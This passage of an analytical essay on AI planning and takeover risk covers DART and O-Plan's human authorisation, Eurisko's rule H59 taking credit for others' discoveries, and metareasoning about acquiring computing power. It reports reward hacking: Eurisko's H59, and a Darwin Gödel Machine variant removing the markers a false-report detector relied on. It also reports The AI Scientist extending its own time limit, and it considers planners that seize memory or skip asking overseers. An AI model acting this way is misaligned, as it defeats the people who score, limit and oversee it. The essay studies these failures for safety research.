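Stucker and Kameny (1993), in *Army Experiences with Deployment Planning in Operation Desert Shield*, divide the deployment into two phases, August to October 1990 and November to January. DART also came too late for most of the first phase. Developers were still building it that autumn, and its first test report is dated 16 November. It could have helped with the second phase, which brought units from Europe, and the US commands for transportation and for Europe did use it that winter.

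When DARPA (2007) interviewed Reis about his time there, he talked about battle simulations, supercomputers and an infrared beacon that the agency had produced in ten days to protect American vehicles from friendly fire, but he did not mention DART. Even after 16 years, this is a surprising omission if DART had repaid the cost of the agency's whole AI programme. The claim that it did seems to rest on a second-hand remark by the head of the agency that funded the work. DART was probably useful, but there is no good evidence that it repaid the money.

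The story is also misleading about what kind of AI succeeded. Berliner and colleagues wrote in December 1992 that DART did not yet include plan generation, the part that would build a detailed plan from a list of major forces. DART's wartime record therefore provides evidence about editing and simulation, but little about the safety of programs that search for plans.

### Who proposes, who edits and who authorises

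DART was part of a wider research effort that also produced programs for generating military plans. Tate says the effort received some $66 million over three phases. In January 1992, the research institute SRI International demonstrated one of these programs at US Central Command and the Pentagon. The program used a planner called SIPE-2 to generate a plan for a large-scale operation, then passed the major forces in that plan towards DART.

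SIPE-2 is a hierarchical planner. It starts with a broad task, such as moving a division to a port, and replaces it with more detailed tasks until it reaches actions someone can carry out. People write the possible replacements in advance. At each stage, a user can choose among them or leave the choice to the program, an arrangement researchers call mixed-initiative planning.

In *PASSAT*, a later system from SRI, the user can start with a rough sketch of a plan, and the program looks for problems in it and proposes fixes. The user can also give general advice, such as a preference for one port over another, which the program helps apply throughout the plan.

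O-Plan, from Tate's group at the University of Edinburgh, made authorisation an explicit part of planning. One user, the task assigner, sets the objectives and decides how far the planner may go. The task assigner might allow the program to outline four options but develop only one in detail, and might authorise people to carry out only that option's first phase. A second user works with the program on the plan. The program can propose and edit, but its permission to continue comes from outside the plan, so it cannot plan a way to get approval, unlike the delivery planner that could log in with the dispatcher's password.

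### Why people kept the final decision

US law is one reason people have overseen these planners. Since 1986, it has made the heads of the military's combatant commands responsible to the President and the Secretary of Defense for carrying out their missions. A commander can use a program's plan but can't pass that responsibility to the program. The law makes the commander accountable for a bad plan, but it does not by itself give the commander enough time or knowledge to notice one.

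People also had practical reasons not to trust the data. Stucker and Kameny found that the Army's computer systems in 1990 were overloaded, hard to use and not always consistent with one another, and that they lacked safeguards for their databases. Staff misunderstood some crucial procedures, including how to enter information about movements. A planner that relied on such records could produce a valid plan for the wrong cargo. DART may have made these errors more visible, since Berliner and colleagues expected easier access to the data to create pressure to improve it.

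The goals were even less certain. Military exercises usually assumed a clear mission and a plan that needed few changes. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the United States had no plan ready to execute and, according to Stucker and Kameny, at first did not have a good idea of its mission or how many troops it might need. Leaders kept the early discussions secret for political reasons, so lower-level staff waited or began planning without clear objectives. Expectations about the enemy then changed almost daily. Nobody could have written a correct goal in a task file, because the people responsible had not yet decided what they wanted.

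Even with a fixed goal, a plan can depend on things the planner's model leaves out. For example, an aircraft may need a country's permission to fly over it. Berliner and colleagues listed choosing routes that account for such permission among the functions that DART supported only partly or not at all. *Using Planning to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* criticizes AI planning research more broadly. Most of that research assumes one all-knowing planner, complete descriptions of every action and a world that nobody else changes, and none of these assumptions held in 1990.

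Stucker and Kameny nevertheless judged the deployment reasonably quick and smooth. The Army selected nearly 300,000 troops and more than a million tons of equipment and supplies for it in six months. Stucker and Kameny gave much of the credit to the staff's intelligence and attitude, along with modern procedures and computerised information. The staff filled gaps in the plans and worked around faulty systems, which a reviewer who sees only a computer's finished draft and approves or rejects it may not be able to do.

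### When drafts arrive in seconds

Language models can draft a plan from ordinary text, without anyone first writing a template for every task. In March 2025, the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, chose Scale AI to lead a project called Thunderforge. It combines language models with simulations to help staff draft and compare plans, starting at the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. Scale said the system would operate under human oversight. The division of roles is much like O-Plan's, but a language model can draft a plan that includes a step that is impossible in practice.

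The US Air Force has measured the speed of automated drafting in a series of experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. The experiments concern air operations, so the results may not carry over exactly to logistics. In September 2025, Robert Claude, a major general in the Space Force, said that software in one experiment had produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds. People had taken about 16 minutes to produce three, so the software was about 400 times as fast per option. Claude added that not all of the software's options were viable.

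The Air Force later published more favourable results. It said that the software's error rate in the second experiment was similar to that of people. In the third, the Air Force judged 97% of the best system's options to be viable, compared with 48% of those from people working without the software. The 97% figure covers only the best system, and the Air Force was assessing its own programme. Still, if the results are even roughly right, requiring people to write every plan would not make the plans more reliable.

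In the second experiment, two of the systems each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Reviewing one system's solutions would take a person more than 100 hours, even at one minute each. Military staffs have traditionally spent two to eight hours working through a single course of action in detail, though that work includes scheduling and assigning forces as well as looking for mistakes.

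Nobody has to read all 6,000, because the software can rank the options and show a commander the best three. But this ranking is subject to the optimizer's curse: an option can reach the top because the software overestimated it. With 300 options for a problem and a 97% success rate, about nine would not be viable. If the error that makes an option unworkable also makes it look faster or cheaper, those nine are more likely than the others to reach the commander, and the success rate among the options shown could be well below 97%.

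Reviewers of a classical planner can save time by checking the few definitions it uses to build every plan. A language model's draft isn't built from such definitions, and each new draft may contain a new kind of mistake. Staff can recover part of the advantage by requiring the model to fill in structured records, like those in DART, and running automatic checks on them. These checks would catch a ship scheduled to arrive before it leaves, but would miss a port too shallow for the ship unless somebody had entered the port's depth.

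Berliner and colleagues wrote in 1992 that the main limit on analysing plans was now the planner's ability to use the new tools. Faster drafting shifts more of the work to review, which people still do slowly. This is tolerable for many deployments, because a ship takes weeks to cross an ocean, so an extra day of checking matters little and staff can correct some mistakes after it sails. Review is more likely to become a formality when an opponent can act within hours, since commanders may then see time spent checking as dangerous. American planners did not face that pressure in 1990, because Iraqi forces did little to interfere while the troops and supplies arrived.

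## Did Eurisko show that symbolic search can turn on its own machinery?

O-Plan could not grant itself permission to continue, but Eurisko had much less separation between its search and the rules that governed it. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, began the project in 1976. Eurisko was a symbolic program, so it used readable concepts and rules rather than a trained neural network. It could rewrite the rules that guided its own search, and one rule it wrote got a nearly perfect score by taking credit for discoveries it had not made. This makes Eurisko the main counterexample to the view that symbolic search is inherently harmless.

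Eurisko searched for concepts and rules that scored well. It was not a classical planner, because it had no goal state to reach.

### AM and the space of short programs

Eurisko grew out of AM, the Automated Mathematician, which Lenat wrote for a doctoral thesis. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that Lenat gave AM 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred rules of thumb. (Lenat called these rules heuristics, using the word more broadly than in A*, where it means an estimate of the distance to the goal.) One rule was to study the inverse of any interesting function, which led AM from multiplication to divisors. Another was to look for extreme cases, which led it to numbers with only two divisors, the primes. AM then proposed Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes.

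As Lenat explained in *EURISKO* (1983), AM was really searching through short Lisp programs. Each concept had a small function that tested whether something was an example of it. The function for "set of sets" checked that an object was a set and that all its members were sets. AM could replace "set" with "list" and get a working definition of a list of lists. Lisp is so close to mathematics that small changes like this often produced a sensible new concept.

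That stopped working as the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page. After about 200 discoveries, AM began to define concepts like numbers that are both odd and even. Johnson reports that the share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to less than 10%.

Some researchers doubted that AM had achieved as much as it seemed to. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, used the program as an example of research built on impressive programs whose methods remain obscure. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, describes rebuilding parts of AM and Eurisko at MIT, and traces AM's step from sets to numbers to a single rule. The rule replaced every item in a list with the same token, T, so that any list of three items became T, T, T. It could not work on its own output, so AM used it only once and could not make a similar step again. AM did find real arithmetic, but Lenat supplied part of the meaning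 by naming the lists of Ts "Numbers".

### Rules stored like any other concept

Lenat decided that AM had stopped making progress because its rules suited sets but not the new concepts it had found. He therefore tried to make the program discover rules as well. Early attempts failed because each rule consisted of two large blocks of code, an IF and a THEN, and almost any change made the rule useless. Lenat gradually split the rules into dozens of smaller parts, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to three. Changes then began to produce useful rules.

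Eurisko stored everything it worked with in records called units. The unit for an energy gun, a weapon in a war game, listed what kind of thing it was, how to attack with it, who had created the unit and how much the weapon was worth, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Rules were also units, with slots for their conditions, actions, creator and worth, so a rule that could edit concepts could also edit other rules.

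The program ran in a loop:

1. Choose a topic, such as games or number theory. Each topic has an agenda, a list of tasks with ratings and reasons.
2. Recheck the reasons for the top task, and move it down the agenda if they no longer hold.
3. Find rules that may help with the chosen task and run them until they finish or time runs out.
4. Record what happened, and add any new tasks that the results suggest.

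In one run, a rule called H12 had succeeded many times, and another rule was to generalise anything that succeeded often. Eurisko copied H12 and changed an "and" between the copy's conditions to an "or". The copy passed its first test of relevance more often but was no more useful, so Eurisko deleted it. It then wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, including one against replacing "and" with "or" in a rule's conditions. Most of these were too sweeping, so Eurisko followed each only some of the time and recorded how well it worked.

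### Fleets that exploited the rulebook

Eurisko became famous for its success in Trillion Credit Squadron, a contest based on the science-fiction game Traveller. Players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of up to 100 warships. Each ship has about 50 design parameters with around ten values each, which allows roughly 10⁵⁰ designs for a single ship.

Lenat added 146 units by hand to describe the game and supplied a starting fleet of 20 large ships. Eurisko changed the fleet, simulated a battle and compared the two sides to guess why the winner had won. It turned the best guesses into rules for later designs. The worth of the energy gun fell from 500 to 100, for example, because ships could carry enough armour to make it harmless.

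Lenat's fleet at the Origins convention in July 1981 had 96 ships. Most were slow and heavily armoured, with many small missile weapons. In a typical battle, an opponent with 20 ships had 15 left after the first exchange of fire, while Lenat had 81. After the fifth exchange, the opponent had none.

Eurisko found one of its best ideas by accident. In a simulated battle, a tiny, agile ship survived round after round because nothing could hit it. Eurisko added similar ships to the fleet, along with a few whose only use was to destroy an enemy's tiny ship. In the final, Lenat pointed out that the tiny ship could hold the line while the rest of the fleet withdrew for repairs, as many times as necessary. The opponent surrendered without firing.

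Lenat acknowledged that Eurisko had found loopholes in the rules rather than principles of naval warfare. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced its size to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. A real navy that copied these ships would be relying on errors in a world model. The tournament used the same rules as the simulation, so the errors were just as useful in the contest.

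People exploited the rulebook too. In *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, a draft of possible changes, Housman (1982) complains that players used robot pilots to get round a limit on pilots, and bought extra weapons mainly because of how the rules counted damage. Lenat's ships carried a single laser for much the same reason, to absorb hits. The 1981 runner-up's fleet was also heavily armoured with few large weapons, though less extreme.

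The organisers changed the rules for 1982. One change banned repairs, which made the unhittable ship nearly worthless. One of Eurisko's more general rules, to choose nearly extreme values, still applied. Most ships in the new fleet were very fast and had no armour, and Lenat won again.

Lenat, who had never played the game before the first tournament, also did much of the work. By the time of the 1983 paper, Eurisko had spent about 1,300 hours of computer time on the game. Lenat read the results about every 12 hours, roughly a hundred times in all, deleting rules that seemed wrong and rewarding those that seemed promising. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%, and said that neither could have won alone.

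### What the records support

Many retellings leave out this division of credit, and some other parts of the story are also less certain than they sound. Lenat's paper calls Eurisko the top-ranked player in the United States after the 1981 win, but Hobby Pages' *Note to Self* (2025) lists three national competitions that year, each with a different winner and no play-off between them. The same page reprints the 1981 fleet, whose 75 main ships weigh 11,100 tons each and have thick armour, although some people imagine a swarm of fragile boats. Descriptions of the ships as both slow and unarmoured probably combine the 1981 and 1982 fleets.

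Lenat told Johnson in 1984 that the organisers had announced the final rules for the second tournament only a week or so in advance. That may be true, but a copy of Housman's draft was in Lenat's computer files by 4 February 1982, five months before the event. Housman proposed ending repairs, limiting missiles and adding a small chance of hitting any ship. The draft does not show which changes the organisers adopted, but Lenat would have learned from it which loopholes they wanted to close.

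The story that the organisers asked Lenat to stay away in 1983 also comes from the interview with Johnson. Lenat said they had threatened to discontinue the tournaments if Eurisko entered and won again. He was still looking forward to the next contest when he revised the 1983 paper in autumn 1982, so the request probably came later. In a version on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, the organisers would have ended the competition if Eurisko had merely entered.

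In his paper, Lenat expected the organisers to ban drop tanks, which are fuel tanks that a ship can jettison. In a mailing-list message, Tom R quotes official corrections to the game that prohibit fleets from relying on these tanks to travel the required distance. This supports the broader claim that the organisers kept closing loopholes. They could do so easily because the game had a new edition of the rules every year.

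### The rule that took credit

Eurisko's fleets existed only in a simulation, so none of them affected the program's own machinery. The trouble came from Eurisko's experiments with rules, and Lenat's paper does not connect that trouble with the tournaments.

H59, one of the first rules Eurisko wrote, soon reached a worth of 999. Lenat and colleagues were excited but could not see why it was so valuable. They watched it run and found that whenever a promising new conjecture appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Eurisko rewarded rules for their discoveries, so H59's worth kept rising.

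H59 could arise without any intention to cheat, although Johnson describes it as a heuristic that had learned how to cheat. Eurisko produced many variants of its rules. One of them, H59, happened to alter the records of credit, and the scoring system favoured it. H59 contained no model of Lenat and no plan to mislead anyone.

This was hard to prevent because any safeguard Lenat added would be more code, and the rules had full access to the code. He eventually put a small part of the program in a protected "meta-level" that the rest could not modify.

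Other experiments damaged the program in different ways. One rule was that all machine-made rules were terrible and should be deleted. That rule was one of the first Eurisko deleted, which solved the problem. While studying Lisp, Eurisko identified atoms, the language's basic symbols, and began to overwrite data attached to them. This could wreck the environment the program was running in, and Lenat wrote that it was hard to stop once Eurisko had the ability.

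A less famous part of the design is more worrying, because users could ask Eurisko to do something but could not order it to. A request became a task with a very high but finite priority, and the program kept control throughout. Eurisko handled interruptions quickly only because some of its rules called for courtesy. Lenat noted that this behaviour was not built in, so a new rule could in principle have weakened it. He reports no case of this, and people could always have switched off the machine.

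### Which safeguard was missing?

Most of the usual safeguards were in place for the Traveller work. Eurisko had a closed model of the game, its only output was a fleet design, and a person reviewed its work every morning. It did have a partial model of itself, with units describing about half of its functions. But the planner on the rover Perseverance also has a partial model of itself and has not caused comparable trouble. The important difference is that the rover's planner cannot edit its own code.

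Eurisko could change its own rules and scoring as part of its search. Suppose the delivery planner could edit the goal in its task file as one of its search steps, and tested each state against the latest version. It could delete both packages from the goal, and the initial state would pass the test. This "plan" would take one step instead of seven and deliver nothing. An ordinary planner's search steps change only descriptions of the world, but when Eurisko tried out a new rule, the rule ran and could change the program doing the searching.

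Eurisko shows that symbolic search can corrupt its own machinery without understanding people or wanting anything, but not that such a search will try to gain power. H59 collected points inside one program, which made the scores less useful to Lenat. Classical planners avoid this failure because their designers don't let actions change the goal test or the search code. A program can even choose which computations to perform without being able to rewrite itself.

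### Why the self-improvement stalled

Eurisko's ability to modify itself did much more to cause faults than to make the program more capable. Lenat had stored the main control loop as units so that Eurisko could improve it, but every attempt led to bugs. In about 500 hours of work on mathematics, the program considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 of them interesting. Only 11 of those were valuable new rules, and none was a powerful rule specific to set theory or number theory.

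Lenat blamed the fragility of large programs, where a random change to one of thousands of connected parts usually causes an error. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown put more weight on the choice of notation. AM did well while its notation fitted its subject, but a notation that suited rules was much harder to find. Haase adds that a program must be able to use each new concept as raw material for the next, which AM could not do with its numbers. LessWrong's account also mentions the labour of entering new concepts by hand for every subject, which led Lenat to start Cyc, a huge database of common-sense knowledge.

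The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a "methodological failure" because nobody had run follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded or failed. That is a little harsh, since Haase thought Lenat's attempts to explain AM were unusual in a field where researchers tended to drop old projects. But outsiders could not easily check the explanations, because Lenat did not share Eurisko's code.

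The code turned up after Lenat's death in 2023. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame describes finding it by searching for file names from Lenat's thesis in an archive of old Stanford files, which had been password-protected while Lenat was alive. The files include AM, Eurisko and material about Traveller. Another programmer, seveno4, has published instructions in *EURISKO* for running the program in a modern version of Interlisp, the dialect Lenat used. Neither reports a new run of the fleet search or a reappearance of H59. It would be worth rerunning the search and checking whether H59 reappears, although the tournament runs took place on Xerox computers and may have used a different version.

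### Programs that now edit programs

Eurisko's clumsiness gave people some protection, because a program that breaks whenever it edits itself can't improve much. Language models have removed much of that protection because they can make sensible changes to long programs. A search over programs no longer depends on lucky edits to three-line pieces.

In 2024, the company Sakana AI and its academic partners introduced The AI Scientist, which used language models to propose experiments, write and run the code, and draft a paper. In some runs, an experiment took too long and the system extended its own time limit, which was in a file it was allowed to edit, instead of making the code faster. The developers recommended running such systems in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access, which is a stronger version of Lenat's protected code.

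The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), from Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia, is closer to Eurisko. It is a coding agent that rewrites its own code, tests each new version on programming problems and keeps an archive of versions to build on. Its success rate on one standard set of problems rose from 20% to 50%, a much clearer gain than Eurisko ever made by modifying itself. The researchers did not let it change the tests or the underlying language model. In a separate experiment, they rewarded it for no longer making false reports about its tool use. One version could not reach the scoring program, but got a high score by removing the markers that the program relied on to detect false reports.

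Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, separates the search from the scoring more cleanly. A user marks which parts of a program it may change and supplies another program to score the results. Language models propose changes, and the system builds on the versions that score well. Unlike H59, it cannot raise a score by editing the scorer, but it can still find loopholes, as Eurisko did in Traveller. Mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve, including Terence Tao, found that it readily exploited weaknesses in their scoring programs, such as a tolerance for small numerical errors. They had to tighten the scoring before they could trust the results.

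## What changes when a planner reasons about its own computation?

A program can control how it thinks without being able to edit its own code. Chess engines do this when they decide how long to spend on a move. Researchers use the term metareasoning for deciding which computations to perform and when to stop thinking and act. Metareasoning matters to takeover risk because of Bostrom's second danger, in which a program that plans its own search starts by acquiring more computers. In 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set out a mathematical theory of metareasoning that is precise enough to show what a program would need before it could seek more computing power.

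### The value of a computation

Russell and Wefald treated each computation as an action that changes only the program's beliefs and has a cost, usually time. Its value is the expected improvement in the program's final choice, minus that cost. De Sabbata, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, give a formula equivalent to this one:

VOC(c) = E[max U(a | b′)] − max U(a | b) − cost(c)

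VOC(c) is the value of computation c. The program's beliefs are b before the computation and b′ after it. U(a | b) is the expected worth of action a under beliefs b, and "max" takes the best action. The program doesn't know the result in advance, so E averages over the possible results. The program performs the computation with the highest value, or stops and acts if none has a positive value.

Suppose a game program has to choose between two moves. Move A is worth 0.55. Move B looks worth 0.50, but one more simulation would show that it is worth either 0.70 or 0.30, with equal chance. The program would play B if the simulation shows 0.70 and A if it shows 0.30, for an average of (0.70 + 0.55) / 2 = 0.625. That is 0.075 more than it would get by playing A without the simulation. The program should run the simulation if the computation would reduce the value of the result by 0.03, but not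 if it would reduce it by 0.10.

A computation that can't change the program's choice has no value, however much it reveals. For example, if the simulation could only show that B is worth 0.54 or 0.46, the program would play A either way.

Working out the value of a computation is itself a computation. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, point out that resources used for metareasoning are no longer available for the problem itself. In the example, the simulation brings a net gain of 0.045 after subtracting 0.03 for running it. If deciding whether to run it uses up another 0.05, the program would have done better to play A at once.

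### When to stop thinking

Metareasoning is most useful with an anytime algorithm, which finds a usable answer early and keeps improving it as it runs. LAMA is an anytime planner because it finds a plan quickly and then looks for better ones, whereas A* returns no plan until it finishes.

Suppose LAMA plans for the enlarged delivery company, with its 50 packages. It has a plan of 170 steps after one minute, 160 after two and 157 after three. If each step costs the company £1 and each minute of waiting costs £5, the planner should stop after two minutes, because the third minute costs £5 and saves £3. The planner can't calculate these savings in advance, but its designers can estimate them from earlier runs.

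A planner that works while the trucks are already moving also has to decide how much of its plan to commit to. Most search algorithms for this situation follow a fixed rule, such as always committing to one action. *Metareasoning for Concurrent Planning and Execution* explores letting the algorithm decide during the search.

Under the simplest stopping rule, a planner evaluates each computation as though it were the last. Russell and Wefald used this assumption in a program for the board game Othello. Their paper *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* shows that the assumption is untenable in general. Even so, their program soundly beat one that used alpha-beta search, and it examined significantly fewer positions.

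The assumption fails because it often takes more than one computation to change a decision. Suppose move A wins 70% of the time and the program knows nothing about move B, so it treats every winning rate for B as equally likely. One simulated win raises the estimate for B to 67%, which is still below A's 70%, so a program that considers only one simulation ahead stops immediately. But two wins in a row, which happen a third of the time, raise the estimate to 75%. Running both simulations therefore raises the expected winning rate by about 1.7 percentage points, although running only one would not raise it at all. *MCTS Based on Simple Regret* (2012) describes this kind of premature stopping as a serious problem for the standard method.

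### Choosing which moves to simulate

*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) applied the theory to Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaZero later used. Programs of the time usually chose simulations with a rule called UCT, which comes from the mathematics of slot machines. A gambler who tries a bad machine loses money, but simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one. UCT therefore runs too few simulations of moves that look poor, and it has no rule for when to stop simulating.

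Hay and colleagues modified a strong Go program called Pachi. At the current position, the modified program estimated an upper limit on the value of each possible simulation and ran the most promising one. Deeper in the tree it still used UCT, because the theory didn't yet cover those choices. When no simulation seemed worth the computing time, it played a move and saved the unused simulations for later moves. On a small 9 × 9 board, with 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64% of games against the UCT-only version. Its advantage was smaller when it had far more simulations, because saving them was then less useful.

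They also proved that the best policy for a program of this kind performs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of each computation. In the first example, knowing everything about both moves would add 0.075. If the program had to learn this through small simulations that cost 0.001 each, the best policy would run at most 75 of them on average. In some problems a single run can be any length, but very long runs are extremely unlikely.

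This limit answers part of Bostrom's worry about an AI that keeps recounting its paperclips. Each recount carries a penalty and leaves less doubt to remove, so a program that follows the theory will eventually stop. If computing carries no penalty, however, the limit is infinite.

### Language models that set their own thinking time

Many language models now make a version of this decision. They reason in tokens, the small pieces of text they read and write, and more reasoning takes more time and money. De Sabbata and colleagues trained three small models with a reward based on the formula. The reward was higher if the reasoning made the correct answer more likely, and lower if the reasoning was long. The trained models generated 20% to 27% fewer tokens than models trained with an earlier method, at about the same accuracy.

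AI companies have since built adaptive thinking into their main products. In an example from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.1 for developers* (2025), GPT-5.1 answered a simple question about a programming command with about 50 tokens, while GPT-5 used about 250. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude decides for each request whether to think and how much. The user can set an effort level, which Claude treats as guidance, and a hard limit on tokens.

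Models are worse at dividing a limited supply of tokens among several tasks. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven models exams with up to 20 mathematics questions. Each question had a stated number of points, and one token budget covered the whole exam. The models mostly worked through the questions in order and ran out of tokens. In the longest exams, the effort a question received had a correlation of −0.48 with its position but only 0.11 with its points. One model, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, did substantial work on fewer than five of the 20 questions on average. Telling the models to plan their time spread the effort more evenly but did not direct it to the questions worth the most points.

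Stronger models may do better, and current models may already have some of the ability. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that models have information about when to stop, but that the usual way of generating their text hides it.

In *Thinking Before Thinking*, Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) built a system that reasons explicitly about its own computation. A language model acts as controller and assigns work to other copies of the model. In each cycle, the controller reviews what the workers have found, proposes several next steps, judges which is worth the computation it requires, and writes the instructions. It can also stop and submit an answer. The controller's own calls to the model count against the same budget as the workers' calls.

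They tested it on ProgramBench, where the task is to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that can be run but not read. With GPT-5.5 and a budget of 1,200 calls, the system passed 71.5% of the hidden tests, compared with 63.7% for a simpler controller that chose each step in a single call and 58.0% for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. At small budgets, the extra deliberation could use more calls than it was worth, as Horvitz and Breese would have expected. With Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 400 calls, the system scored 56.6% and the simpler controller 62.7%.

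The simpler controller used only about 18% of its 1,200-call allowance with GPT-5.5, while the more deliberate one used nearly all of its allowance with every model. Better metareasoning can therefore make extra computing power more useful, and so more worth acquiring for any system that can get it.

### What it would take to seek more computing power

In the standard theory, a program chooses from a fixed set of computations that, according to *Learning to select computations* (2017), "have no external effects". The program therefore cannot acquire anything. Even if it chose its computations perfectly, it would never rent a server, because renting a server is not in the set.

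A planner can reason about changing its supply of computing power only if a designer adds an action that changes the supply and a model that predicts the effect on later computations. Suppose the game program faces the choice between A and B many times, and each simulation costs 0.10, so it never runs one. It then gets an action, "rent a faster server", which lowers the cost of a simulation to 0.03. Each choice is now worth 0.595 instead of 0.55. If the rental costs 0.5, the total gain first exceeds that cost on the twelfth choice. The program will therefore rent the server if its objective covers a hundred choices, but not if it covers only one.

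When a planner reasons about its own computation, gaining more computing power becomes an instrumental subgoal, as Omohundro predicted, and the time horizon matters, as Drexler argued. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) studies a similar choice, in which a learner can do extra work once to widen the range of explanations it can consider and benefit for as long as it keeps working.

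The program's incentive to get more computing is limited here too. Even unlimited computing with no penalty for its use would add only 0.075 to the value of each choice, so over a hundred choices the program would never accept a penalty above 7.5 to get it. But the limit applies only to harms that somebody has included in the model. If the new action shuts down every other program on the machine and the model assigns no penalty to it, any gain justifies the action, even for a single choice. Russell's coffee robot pressed its button for the same reason.

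Real systems differ a lot in what they can do about their supply:

| System | What it decides | How it can affect its supply of computing |
|---|---|---|
| Hay and colleagues' Go program | Which move to simulate, and when to stop | Saves unused simulations for later moves |
| Claude answering one request | Whether to think, and how much | Spends up to a limit that the user sets |
| Dahal and colleagues' controller | What work to assign, and when to stop | Spends from a fixed allowance |
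| The AI Scientist | Which experiments to run, and how | Could edit the file that held its time limit |

The AI Scientist is the only system in the table that got more computing time than its developers had allowed, and the only one whose ordinary actions could change the limit. It did not need a theory of metareasoning to get the extra time.

Computing and acting are less separate in any agent that uses tools. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), a paper on agents that operate ordinary computer screens, says that one tool may both return information and carry out actions. Dahal and colleagues note that their coding workers can change the environment they run in. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 with a tool that lets the model propose computer commands, which the developer's software then executes. If the developer's account can rent servers, the model in effect can too. Limits can also have gaps.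 For example, Anthropic's maximum applies to each request separately, so it doesn't limit the total for a task that takes many requests.

Metareasoning could also weaken human review. A forum post, *How should LLM agents spend their test time compute*, suggests a controller that weighs thinking longer, using a tool and asking a human as alternative uses of a budget. This would spare people pointless questions. But the formula gives a question value only if the answer might improve the choice, and the program estimates this from its own model. If the delivery planner's model treats disconnecting the stop as certainly harmless, the planner calculates no benefit from asking the dispatcher and doesn't ask, even though this is when the dispatcher's answer would matter most. O-Plan avoids this problem because its planner doesn't choose whether to ask for permission.

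### Gwern's case against tools

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that people will turn tools into agents partly because of competition and partly because a system that chooses its own computations will be more capable than one that does not. A neural network can choose which parts of its input to examine and how long to work on them. During training, a system can choose which examples to learn from, and it can help design the next network. According to Gwern, most data and most computations teach a system very little, so it gains a lot by finding the few that matter. An agent can also decline to act whenever acting doesn't help, so in principle it should never do worse than a tool.

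Later evidence supports the claim about capability. Hay and colleagues' program, adaptive thinking, and Dahal and colleagues' controller all benefited from choosing their own computations. But Gwern uses "action" for both internal choices about computation and actions in the outside world. By that definition, choosing which move to simulate is an action, and AlphaZero was already an agent inside its search. Most of the essay's examples are internal choices like this one, so a developer can get much of the benefit without giving a system access to anything outside its own computation.

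Gwern would reply that this line is hard to maintain. The essay denies that there is a "hard Cartesian boundary" between an algorithm and its environment. It describes many layers between them and says the algorithm can gain more by modeling and controlling each further layer. It cites Google engineers who proposed learned systems for assigning programs to servers and managing memory. Such a system models computing hardware much as the delivery planner models trucks. Gwern also warns that a powerful tool might find dangerous subgoals while "planning how to plan". That could happen in a system with the additions described above, but a program that can only choose among simulations cannot express such a subgoal.

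### A search that uses up the memory

A program can also gain computing power without choosing to. In a forum discussion of why chess engines never shut down other programs to free up resources, one commenter described how a tree search might do so by accident. If the programmer forgets to limit the memory used by the search tree, or sets the limit wrongly, the tree can grow until the machine runs out of memory. The operating system then ends a program to free some, but not always the one that caused the shortage. If it ends other programs, the search has more memory and can examine more positions.

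So far this is only a bug. But suppose the engine learns from its results how to expand its tree. If examining a very wide range of moves early in a game leads to better evaluations later, it might learn to do so more often. Training would then favour a habit that shuts down other programs, though the engine has no information that those programs exist. Eurisko's rule H59 spread in much the same way, because the scoring happened to reward it. The commenter's scenario was hypothetical, and the commenter conceded that AlphaZero's design might be unable to pick up the pattern. In a partial precedent, a program evolved to play a version of tic-tac-toe learned to make the board so large that its opponents crashed trying to handle it.

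Another participant replied that the story depends on details of memory management, not on whether the engine has a goal. That seems right, and it shows a gap in the protection that a closed world model gives. The model limits what a plan can contain, but the search for that plan still uses a real machine's memory. Even the original delivery planner, with no learning and no model of computers, could disrupt other software if given a large enough problem, and reading its domain file would not reveal this risk. An operating system can prevent such disruption with a fixed memory limit, such as the eight gibibytes that Corrêa and colleagues allowed each planner in their tests.

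## Do powerful learned planners share the features that keep classical ones harmless?

Corrêa and colleagues imposed the eight-gibibyte limit when they compared classical planners with language models. A language model that can plan is a learned planner, because its planning ability comes mainly from training rather than from a hand-written model and search procedure. AlphaZero and MuZero also owe much of their strength to training, but each trained copy can play only the game it was trained on. A language model can write a delivery plan, and can just as easily write an email to the dispatcher or a command for the dispatcher's computer. The good record of classical planners is reassuring about language models that might replace them only if those models share the features behind that record.

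### How well do language models plan?

Corrêa and colleagues took eight domains from the 2023 planning competition, including parcel transport, elevators and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and generated 45 new tasks in each. Every model received the two PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. The models had no tools, so they could not run a planner or test their answers with code. The validator VAL checked each plan. The researchers also made a scrambled version of every task by replacing the names of all actions, facts and objects with random strings. This change makes no difference to a classical planner.

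| Planner | Tasks solved (of 360) | Solved with scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |
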